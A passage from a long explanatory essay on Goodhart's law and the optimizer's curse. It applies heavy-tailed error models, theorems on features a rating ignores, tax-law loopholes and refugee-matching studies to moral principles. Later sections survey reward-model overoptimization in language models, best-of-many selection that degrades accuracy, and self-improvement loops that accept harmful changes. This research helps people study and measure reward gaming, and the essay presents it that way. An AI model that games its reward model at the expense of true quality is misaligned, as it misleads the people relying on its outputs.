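If true value is defined by reflection, some extreme options may have no true value. Alexander feels that morality means following all moral principles at once, so every outcome past the point where they diverge repels him. One commenter objects that this disgust must come from somewhere, which suggests that he has a definite moral system after all. Another replies that an instinctive reaction is not yet a moral judgment, and that careful reflection might produce no verdict on some cases. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a principle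 overrates those options.

A third commenter suggests adjusting several moral systems so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then choosing the option whose lowest rating under any of them is highest. This is the pessimistic strategy described earlier, and it would stop the optimizer from choosing any universe that is an abomination under one of the systems.

### Does noise count as Goodhart's law?

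Some critics think the "regressional" category stretches Goodhart's law too far. The law describes a measure that stops working once people aim at it, but in the model of value plus noise, an imperfect measure remains as useful among the highest ratings as anywhere else. Someone who cannot measure the goal perfectly will, unsurprisingly, fail to optimize it perfectly. These critics would either drop the category or reserve the name for failures beyond this unavoidable one.

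The blog post *The reverse Goodhart problem* makes a similar distinction. It is trivially true that aiming at U raises V by less than aiming at V would. The claim that V eventually starts to fall is substantive, and it need not hold for every measure.

Even in the simple model, the correlation between U and V weakens at the top. If it is 0.8 across all options, it is only about 0.38 among the top 1% by rating, because their ratings differ so little. But an extra point of rating still predicts the same extra true value, so the relationship has not collapsed in any way that should change the choice. The critics seem right about the word, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what the law's originators discussed. The grouping is still useful for studying overrated options, because noise and failure at extremes both affect which options an optimizer selects.

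### Which kind favours overrated options, and which makes things worse

Both kinds of error lead an optimizer towards overrated options and away from underrated ones, because the first three steps in the proof of the optimizer's curse hold whatever causes the errors. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of Garrabrant's taxonomy, accordingly describes its mechanisms as ways that a search for high ratings finds places where U exceeds V.

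Yudkowsky illustrates a further asymmetry with a machine that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but covering everything in microscopic smiling faces would produce the most smiles and no happiness. Likewise, a society that was best by every standard would probably rate fairly well under the principle that counts only pleasure and pain, but the society with the highest rating under that principle might be almost worthless.

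A measure that never overrates an option can still lead to a worse choice. *The reverse Goodhart problem* describes a utilitarian who cares about average welfare but aims to do the best for whoever is worst off. An average can never be lower than its lowest member, so rating a policy by the worst-off person's welfare never overstates the average. A commenter still expects average welfare to fall when people go from mostly favouring the worst off to considering nobody else. Suppose one policy gives the worst-off person 10 and the average person 50, and another gives them 11 and 12. The utilitarian picks the second and loses 38 points of average welfare. The principle underrates the chosen policy by 1 point and the better one by 40, so the loss comes from undervaluing the better policy.

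When ratings are equally reliable and both values and errors are normally distributed, the regressional kind never makes the highest-rated option a worse bet than a moderately rated one. Noise can do so if very large errors are common enough. The extremal kind can too, as it does in the circle example beyond a rating of 2.1. Garrabrant therefore gives different advice for the extremal kind, which is to choose an option with a high rating, but not one so high that it lies far outside the cases from which people learned to trust the measure.

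Manheim's follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), recommends watching for regime changes and getting an outside check before moving quickly into unfamiliar territory. For a moral principle, the check should come from someone who does not accept it, as with the independent second rating described earlier.

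## When does searching harder make the chosen option worse?

A wider search increases the optimizer's disappointment but often still improves the chosen option. Sometimes it makes the option worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this as the range in which raising the rating strictly lowers true value. In a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model can produce three answers to a question, and each answer's rating depends partly on its real quality and partly on an irrelevant feature.

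| Answer | How often the model produces it | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A single answer has an average true value of 0.74. Taking the best-rated of five raises the average to 0.84, because A usually appears and is rated above B. With 50 answers the average drops to 0.58, because C has probably appeared, and with 200 it drops to 0.41.

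Whether searching a larger set of options makes the chosen one worse depends on how common very large errors are, which options have them, and what the rating leaves out.

### Light and heavy tails

Height has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, so if two men have a combined height of 13 feet 6 inches, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two people have a combined wealth of two billion dollars, probably only one of them is very rich.

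Formally, a quantity X has a heavy tail if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. This means that the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above average are also more than five above. With a heavy-tailed power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x², 64% of the values above 4 are also above 5.

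A rating is the sum of the true value V and the error X. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, use this to work out how hard one should optimize. Their optimizer picks at random among the options rated at least t, and they study how the average true value changes as t rises. They assume errors are independent of true values. If both are normally distributed, an option with a very high rating probably has a fairly high value and a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either is rare. If both have heavy tails, a very high rating probably comes almost entirely from one of them.

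Their main results, leaving out some technical conditions, are:

- If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.
- If the errors have a heavy tail and the tail of the true values is lighter by more than a factor of x, the average true value falls back to that of an option picked at random.
- If the true values have the heavier tail by the same margin, the very highest ratings come from real value, and the error shrinks to its ordinary average.

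The difference appears even with two kinds of plan. Suppose half of all plans are worth 10 and half are worth 0, so a random plan is worth 5 on average. The table gives the average true value of the plans rated above various levels, for three kinds of error.

| Rating above | Normal errors (standard deviation 5) | Exponential errors (average 5) | Power-law errors (average 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
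| 20 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 5.1 |

A good plan needs an error above 40 to get a rating above 50, while a worthless plan needs an error above 50. With normal errors, an error above 40 is about 80 million times as likely as one above 50. With exponential errors, it is about 7 times as likely, and this ratio is the same at any rating threshold. With power-law errors, which exceed x with probability 1/x², it is only 1.6 times as likely, and the ratio keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. Power-law errors harm a hard search the most, even though they are the smallest on average.

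El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find the same pattern when true values are spread evenly between two limits. With power-law errors, the average true value rises, peaks and falls back to where it began. As a rough guide, they suggest that selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between ratings and true values. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

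### Useless or harmful?

When an option's error is independent of its true value, even the hardest search does no worse on average than a random pick. The technical appendix *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this by first fixing the error at some amount x. An option then reaches the threshold t only if its true value is at least t − x, and requiring a minimum true value cannot lower the average true value. This holds for every x, so it also holds when the error varies.

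A reader of the original post therefore objected to the word "catastrophic", since a result no better than a random pick only leaves us where we started. One author replied that the word alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model completely loses one skill while learning another. He added that a random outcome may be a disaster if the agent is powerful. Similarly, a plan drawn at random from everything a government could do would probably be much worse than carrying on as now.

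### When bad options have the largest errors

The guarantee fails if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose half of all plans are harmless and worth 10, and half are harmful and worth −100, so a random plan is worth −45 on average. A principle overrates or underrates each harmless plan by 10, with equal probability. It underrates each harmful plan by 0.1, except for a 1 in 10,001 chance that it overrates the plan by 1,000. For both kinds of plan, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10.

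| Plans compared (half of each kind) | Average true value of the top-rated plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | −33 |
| 100,000 | −99 |

An optimizer who compares ten plans almost always picks a harmless one. With 100,000 plans, the principle has almost certainly overrated at least one harmful plan by 1,000, and the optimizer does much worse than someone who picks at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage can be unlimited. In their example, the errors again average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of true value, but their tails are heaviest where the true value is lowest. The average true value of a plan falls towards minus infinity as its rating rises.

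Light tails do not guarantee success either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, start with normally distributed true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, an option rated 20 is worth 4 on average. Now suppose the principle becomes perfectly accurate for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1, and keeps the same errors for those in between. An option rated 20 is then almost certainly one of those in between, so it is worth at most 1. The more accurate principle gives a worse result because excellent options no longer have large upward errors to keep them ahead of the mediocre ones. (The paper says the average true value tends to 0 as the rating rises, apparently by mistake. Higher ratings favour the best of the mediocre options, so it tends to 1.)

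Critics of Thomas and Kwa's model most often attack its assumption of independence. One reviewer argues that the failures people usually worry about are extremal, which is nothing like random noise. Thomas and Kwa agree that the assumption fails in real life. Ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, although a few excellent ones, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. Moral choices seem similar, since sedating a population matters more than building a swimming pool and is also harder to judge.

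### Benign, weak and strong forms

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies cases by what happens as the required rating rises.

| Form | Average true value | Correlation between rating and true value among the top-rated options |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
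| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which further optimization does harm.)

The benign form occurs when true values and errors are jointly normal and the true values vary more. Let *a* be the variance of the true values, *b* the variance of the errors and *c* their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to have higher errors. For a high threshold *m*, the average true value of the options rated above it is about

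m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, the average is 0.8 times the threshold. If *c* is 1, so that the principle tends to overrate good options, the average falls to 0.71 times the threshold. If *c* is −1, the average equals the threshold, because a good option has to overcome a downward error to reach it. Searching harder helps in all three cases.

Their example of the strong form combines light-tailed true values with heavy-tailed errors that mostly affect poor options. True values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. In one version, an option worth *g* has a chance of e^(−g(x² − 1)) of an error larger than x, for any x above 1. An option worth 1 therefore has practically no chance of an error above 10 (about 10^(−43)), while an option worth 0.01 has a 37% chance. Across all options, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x².

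| Rating above | Share of options | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| (all options) | all | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 in 98 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1 in 400 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |

Selecting only options rated above 4 nearly doubles the average true value, because some options get that rating by being good. Much higher ratings are almost impossible without a huge error, and only nearly worthless options have errors that large. For a high threshold *m*, the average true value is about 1/m², so it approaches zero as the threshold rises.

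A lighter tail makes the average true value fall faster. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ across all options, the average true value above a rating of 100 is about one millionth instead of one ten-thousandth. Large errors are rarer in this version, but they occur only in options even closer to worthless. So when errors depend on true values, the weight of the tail is a poor guide to how much harm searching harder does.

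### Finding the turning point in advance

Nobody has measured the tails of a moral principle's errors, and we can learn little about them from ordinary cases. In the earlier example, someone who checked the ratings of 1,000 harmful plans would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the error that makes a wide search fail.

A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post suggests averaging many independent ratings to smooth out heavy tails. This helps less than it seems to, because a single huge error can dominate an average. If the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x², the average of five errors exceeds 100 about one time in 50,000, compared with one in 10,000 for a single error. The median of five exceeds 100 only about one time in 100 billion, because at least three of the errors would have to exceed 100. The errors have to be independent, as with the second rating described earlier.

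Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems, and that nobody can locate the turning point beforehand. The second claim fits the examples above, but the first goes beyond the theorems, which show what follows from each kind of error but not how common each kind is.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximizes an imperfectly specified goal. In the model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the specification contains an astronomical amount of information. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a modest amount of information can be enough to improve on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

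### What happens to features the rating ignores

A different set of results needs no assumptions about random errors. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a state of the world consists of several features that people value, such as happiness and beauty. The model has these assumptions:

- True value rises whenever any feature rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and more of any feature always costs more.
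- Each feature has a minimum.
- The rating depends on only some of the features, and it rises whenever any of those does.

Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every feature the rating ignores is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose an ignored feature were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free resources without lowering the rating, and the optimizer could spend them on a feature the rating counts. The rating could then still rise, so the state would not be final.

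Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends online content. Its value depends on four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, total value first rises, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair of features.

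The first theorem does not imply that the final state is bad, and Neth gives an example in which it is ideal. Two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the rating counts only y. Maximizing y drives x to zero, but it also maximizes the true value because each unit of y adds twice as much value as a unit of x.

### Neth's two-feature example

Neth's main example shows that the same rating can do harm or good depending on where one starts. Let x be happiness and y beauty, neither of which can be negative, and let the true value be x + y. The resource limit is

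2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If an optimizer maximizes happiness alone, beauty falls to zero, which leaves 2^x ≤ 19 and a happiness of about 4.25. The total is then 4.25 as well.

True value falls from 6 to 4.25 when the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 when it is (2, 2). The intermediate states show that even the second optimizer can continue past the point where true value is highest.

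| Happiness (the rating) | Most beauty still affordable | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Someone who starts at (2, 2) can raise happiness to 4 without giving up any beauty, which brings the total from 4 to 6. Going on to the maximum raises happiness by only 0.25 and lowers beauty by 2. The final total of 4.25 is slightly better than the starting total, but much worse than the 6 they would have had by stopping early.

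### Why Neth rejects the compactness condition

A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describes when ignoring features must eventually do harm. It uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any true value we pick, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that value must be compact, setting aside the features' minimums. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or falls below the chosen value.

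The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete rating eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that some ignored feature has a low enough minimum. Neth thinks Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

It is too weak because the harm depends on that proviso. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet the optimizer who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, happiness could rise only to about 4.32, and the total would drop to −5.68.

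Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true value that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of feasible states worth at least 0 includes states in which one feature has fallen as far as we like, so the set is unbounded in that direction. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state as before, and maximizing happiness from (3, 3) is just as harmful, but Compactness now fails. Compactness therefore depends on which numbers we assign to the states, even when their order is unchanged, so it does not seem to capture what goes wrong.

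### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions instead. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one ignored feature above its minimum. Maximizing the rating drives all ignored features to their minimum, so it cannot lead to the best state when this condition holds. The happiness example meets the condition because beauty is 3.32 in the best state, which is above its minimum.

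The second condition, Actual Balance, compares the result with the present, because missing the best possible state matters less if things still improve. It holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximizing the rating eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds if the present state is (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if the present state is (2, 2).

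Both conditions require less of true value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best, and Actual Balance requires only that states have an order, which may be incomplete. Neth defends Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, if a university department maximizes its number of publications, no number of papers makes up for reducing their significance to the minimum.

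Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. By the first theorem, an optimizer that maximizes happiness alone will remove all the beauty, so anyone who grants that a world without beauty would be worse than ours has nearly granted that such maximizing would end badly. The judgment that such a world would be worse has to come from ethics, not from the theorem.

### Do moral principles meet these conditions?

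The principle that counts only pleasure and pain meets some of these conditions. Its rating always rises with more pleasure, and it ignores knowledge and autonomy. If those matter in themselves, Actual Balance is plausible for a free and educated society, because few people who value them would give up all their knowledge and autonomy for bliss. It is less plausible for a society of starving, uneducated slaves, which is more like the starting point (2, 2). Hedonists reject Actual Balance for every society, since they think the principle ignores nothing of value.

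The assumption about costs is more doubtful. In the model, reducing an ignored feature always frees resources for the others, but knowledge and autonomy often help people get pleasure. A government that wanted only pleasure would have reason to keep its doctors and farmers educated. Only if machines could do the work of these people, as in the example of the sedated population, could it reduce knowledge to the minimum without losing pleasure. The theorem therefore fits an optimizer with advanced technology better than one without it.

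The theorem does not apply to a rule such as "do not lie", because someone who tells no lies cannot raise his rating further. But he still has to choose among honest acts. If he chooses the most profitable one, the theorem can apply to profit, and he will sacrifice anything that neither honesty nor profit requires.

The theorem also covers only the final state, and Neth acknowledges that it doesn't establish how quickly an optimizer gets there. He quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the harm arrives. For a moral principle, how close the world gets to the final state depends more on the power of whoever follows the principle than on time. One person who pursues pleasure all his life will hardly change how much knowledge there is in the world, while a government that can sedate everyone could destroy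 most of it in a day.

### Changing the measure or stopping early

If an incomplete rating does harm, one could find out the true value and maximize that instead. Neth compares the value given up to find it out with the value lost by relying on the rating. In the happiness example, maximizing the true value gains 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 over maximizing happiness, so it is worth giving up as much as 2.39 to learn the true value. Often, though, nobody can discover it.

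Another response is to require only that an agent's preferences be consistent, without specifying a utility function. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing some utility function. Neth objects that this function could be anything, so an AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest ways to keep using incomplete ratings safely. If the optimizer can hold every ignored feature constant, a suitable rating rises only when true value does. People can also change the rating as they go. At a happiness of 4 and a beauty of 2, giving up 0.1 of happiness frees enough resources for about 0.34 more beauty, so the rating should start to include beauty. They prove that this process reaches the best state if the rating always includes the features that would add the most and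 the least value per unit of resources, and the other features stay constant.

The proof relies on Compactness, which Neth rejects, and on other assumptions. He also points out that the method requires people to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at every stage. If they could do that, they would have little need for an incomplete rating. Using several ratings helps somewhat, but they may all omit the same thing.

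Neth's most modest proposal, "chill optimization", is to construct the best rating one can, stop optimizing when things start getting worse, and then look for a better rating. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell because harm may be delayed or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. True value may also fall from the beginning. Whoever decides when to stop cannot rely on the principle alone, because a committed hedonist would see happiness keep rising from 4 to 4.25 and find no reason to stop.

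## Where has the selection of overrated cases been observed?

Tax law is the closest real example of a written principle that many people search for mistakes. Statisticians and computer scientists have also observed optimizers choosing overrated options in experiments that measured the options' true value.

### Tax rules that miss a few transactions

A rule is overinclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose and underinclusive if it misses cases within it. Suppose a government wants to tax people who dispose of property at a profit, so it taxes sales. The rule is overinclusive if it taxes a family that sells its house only to buy a similar one nearby. It is underinclusive if it spares an exchange that is a sale in all but name. If we treat the rule as a rating of transactions, taxing the family is an undervaluation error and sparing the exchange is an overvaluation error. (For a rule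 that grants a benefit, the labels swap.)

In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the legal scholar David Weisbach argued that a gap in a tax rule should not be ignored just because few transactions fall into it. When a rule treats an uncommon transaction favourably, people rearrange their affairs to use that transaction, and it becomes common.

His example is the "mixing bowl" partnership. Suppose one person owns a building and another owns a patent, both have risen in value, and each owner wants what the other has. If they swap directly, both owe tax on their gains. But American law generally lets partners put property into a partnership, and take property out, without paying tax at once. The two owners can therefore form a partnership, put in the building and the patent, and later each take out the other's property. The partnership rules suit people starting a business together, but they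 also let people who only want to trade avoid the tax on trading. Congress later added rules that tax such exchanges if they take place within seven years.

Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, sums up Weisbach's point by saying that "slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so". Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule correctly taxes 990 of 1,000 transactions and wrongly spares the other 10, an error rate of 1%. If half of the 990 taxpayers can cheaply switch to the untaxed form, the rule wrongly spares 505 transactions, and its error rate rises above 50%. If an overinclusive rule wrongly taxes 10 transactions, that number falls, because taxpayers who can choose another form will do so. Someone who tested either rule on past transactions would misjudge how it will perform once people know about it.

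### Why anti-abuse rules run only one way

Governments respond with anti-abuse rules, which are deliberately vague and let officials tax a transaction by its substance instead of its form. Taxpayers normally cannot use these rules. For example, the government may argue that a company's share buyback was really a dividend, but a company that pays a dividend cannot later claim that it was really a buyback.

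Levmore sees nothing suspicious in this. An airline may give away the seat of a passenger who reaches the gate less than fifteen minutes before departure, yet it owes the passenger nothing if the plane is late. Passengers could pay more for a contract that bound both sides, but we have no reason to think they would want to. Similarly, most taxpayers would probably rather have lower tax rates than the right to relabel their transactions after the fact.

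A further reason may be that taxpayers choose the form of a transaction. Those whom a rule would treat too harshly can often pick a different form beforehand, while those it would treat too leniently have no reason to change. The lenient mistakes therefore accumulate, and only the government has a motive to correct them. This reason is weaker where people cannot choose the form or cannot afford an adviser to explain their options.

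Levmore also doubts that this adaptation does much harm. He imagines that the government announces a lower tax rate for assets held longer than some minimum period, between three months and five years, but reveals the exact period only after the tax year has ended. Taxpayers could not then tailor their sales to the rule. He thinks such "double blind" rules might be worth trying. But he reasons that if hiding the rule would do more harm than good, adaptation may be a small problem, "annoying but not terribly inefficient".

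Uncertainty about a rule can also make people too cautious. In another of Levmore's examples, motorists face a huge penalty for driving at 56 miles per hour where the limit is 55. If they are unsure how accurately the police measure speed, they may drive at 45. Lawmakers can reduce this overcaution with a safe harbour, which is clearly described conduct that they promise not to penalize.

Like a moral principle, a tax rule sorts acts by general features, and the people who write it cannot foresee every case. But taxpayers want to pay less and do not care about the rule's purpose, so this case is partly an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. They resemble the person who rewords his maxim until it passes Kant's test. Levmore also offers only legal examples and does not measure how many people changed their behaviour.

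### An accurate model that recommends the worst dose

An optimizer can find a model's worst mistake without any motive to exploit it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies decision-makers who fit a statistical model to past data, choose the policy the model rates highest, and then use a model of the same kind to predict how well that policy will work. The paper proves that the predicted benefit can be entirely illusory even if the model is very accurate.

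Their construction can describe a drug. Suppose its benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. Researchers give patients random doses between 0 and 1, measure the benefit perfectly, and fit a straight line that starts at zero. If the peak is at dose *t* and has height *h*, the best-fitting line has slope (1 + t)h / 2, which here is 99.5.

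| Dose | Predicted benefit | Actual benefit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19.9 | 20.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.60 | 59.7 | 60.6 | −0.9 |
| 0.99 | 98.5 | 100 | −1.5 |
| 1.00 | 99.5 | 0 | +99.5 |

The line accounts for about 96% of the variation in benefit. Its predictions are slightly too low for about 99% of the doses, and a quarter of a point too low on average. But the dose with the highest predicted benefit is 1, which does nothing.

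The usual precautions do not prevent this mistake. The researchers assigned the doses at random, so they have not confused the drug's effect with differences between patients, but they have still wrongly assumed a straight line. If they chose the dose with half the data and predicted its benefit with the other half, they would get the same line again, because the error is not due to chance. They could discover the mistake by looking at what happened to patients who received doses very close to 1.

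Few real benefits vanish after a 1% increase in dose, and Bastani and colleagues describe the example as highly stylized. They argue that realistic models, which use many variables, can have more small regions where the predictions are badly wrong.

A second constructed example gives a similar result with a model of the right form. Suppose a refugee's chances of finding work depend on her skills and not on whether she goes to town A or town B, but nearly all past refugees went to B. The data hardly distinguish a general effect of skills from an effect that exists only in B. Statisticians often keep such estimates stable with regularization, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. Here it splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model therefore implies that a lack of skills matters half as much in A as in B, so choosing the town with the better prediction sends unskilled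 refugees to A. The model fits past outcomes well because so few people went to A, but sending unskilled refugees there would not improve their chances of finding work.

### Refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to find out how common the practice is. They found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. All but two evaluated the decision with the same kind of model that had recommended it, and 35 of them used the very same model.

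The researchers then simulated the assignment of refugees to American towns. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal factor and a town factor. Every town had a fixed number of places and all were full, so moving people around could not change the expected number who found work. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more to 43 towns, and repeated this 250 times. All three kinds of model predicted gains, even though none were possible. A method from a well-known 2018 study predicted about 60% more employment. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

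Researchers from the 2018 study replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They looked for refugees whom the resettlement agency had happened to send to the town the algorithm would have chosen. They then counted how many found work, giving more weight to people whose assignment had been unlikely. This check relies on actual employment outcomes rather than the model's predictions.

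| Method | Estimated gain in employment (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 13.2 | Not reported |
| Actual outcomes only | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Outcomes combined with predictions | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Outcomes combined with predictions, local weights | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The actual employment rate was 33.7%, so a gain of 13.2 points would be large. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original estimates show no sign of the winner's curse. They suggest their models may have pulled extreme predictions towards the average, much as Smith and Winkler's correction does. However, the wide intervals are also consistent with a much smaller gain, or with no gain on two of the three checks. Bastani and colleagues say their simulation does not prove that matching is ineffective. Together, the two papers show that choosing by an imperfect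 model can lead to large overestimates of the gain, but does not always do so.

A model with the wrong form resembles a moral principle that leaves something out, and the matching program was not designed to defeat anyone's rules. The main difference is that an agency can count how many refugees found work, while no record lists the true moral value of past decisions. People who evaluate a policy by a moral principle are therefore usually in the position that Bastani and colleagues warn against.

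### Language models and their raters

Developers of language models cannot ask people to judge every answer, so they train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They can then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly, or they can have it write many answers and use the one with the highest rating.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by the computer scientists Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the standard study of the effects of heavy optimization. It used one fixed reward model in place of human judgment and treated that model's outputs as the true value. Other reward models, trained on those outputs, supplied the ratings. As optimization increased, the true value first rose and later fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happened both with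 training and with picking the best of many answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how much the amount of data limits the benefit. In its model, true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the expected improvement over an ordinary answer is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K measures how far optimization has shifted the answers from those the language model would otherwise give. M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. At first K sets the limit, so searching harder can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and only slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%. A formula of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

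Both studies treat one program's rating as the true value of the options another program chooses. This makes the true value measurable, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with that rating.

### Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers

Pessimism, which lowers the rating of uncertain options, has done well in some tests. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among up to 512 answers that a small language model wrote to each question. The questions had known answers, so the true value was whether the chosen answer was correct.

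To measure how unusual an answer is, they trained another network to predict the reward model's internal processing of typical answers. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they used the size of its error as the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with each method's best number of candidates and then with 512 candidates.

| Test | Highest rating | Highest rating after the penalty | Smallest penalty, ignoring the rating |
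|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Without the penalty, searching through more answers eventually made the results worse on all three tests. On the reasoning test, almost every answer ranked first among 512 was wrong. The penalty greatly reduced the decline on that test and on school mathematics, but it helped only slightly on harder mathematics.

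The penalty network had trained only on school mathematics. On the other two tests, as the last column shows, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's ratings. The reward model was apparently so unreliable on those tests that using it made the results worse. The moral equivalent of picking the most typical answer would be to do whatever is most familiar, even in a society used to a bad institution.

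The size of the penalty also mattered. In a separate comparison on school mathematics, the reward model alone chose correctly among 512 answers 71.2% of the time. A penalty weight of 20% raised this to only 72.5%, while a weight of 80% raised it to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues could see which weight worked because they knew the right answers, but someone who applies pessimism to a moral principle has no known answers to check against.

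### Systems that test their own changes

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a few tasks and keeping it if the score rises. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculate how overrated a harmful change is when it passes such a test.

Suppose the measured effect of a change equals its true effect plus normally distributed noise. If the change does harm equal to *h* standard deviations of the noise, it passes only when the noise exceeds *h*. The average noise among the changes that pass is then

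φ(h) / (1 − Φ(h)),

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(h) is the chance that the noise is below *h*. Hu and Tang give the result for *h* = 1, and the other rows of the table follow from the same formula. Effects and errors are in standard deviations of the noise.

| True effect of the change | Chance that it passes | Average overrating if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 2.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 |
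| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| +1 | 84% | 0.29 |
| +2 | 98% | 0.06 |

Before the test, the expected error is zero for every change. But if a change that does one unit of harm passes, it will on average seem to do about half a unit of good. The worse an accepted change is, the more the test must have overrated it.

The table is symmetrical in that a change that does one unit of good fails the test 16% of the time, and the test then underrates it by 1.53. When the only options are to change or stay the same, wrongly rejecting this change is as bad as wrongly accepting the harmful one. Overvaluation errors do more damage overall only if harmful proposals are more common than helpful ones.

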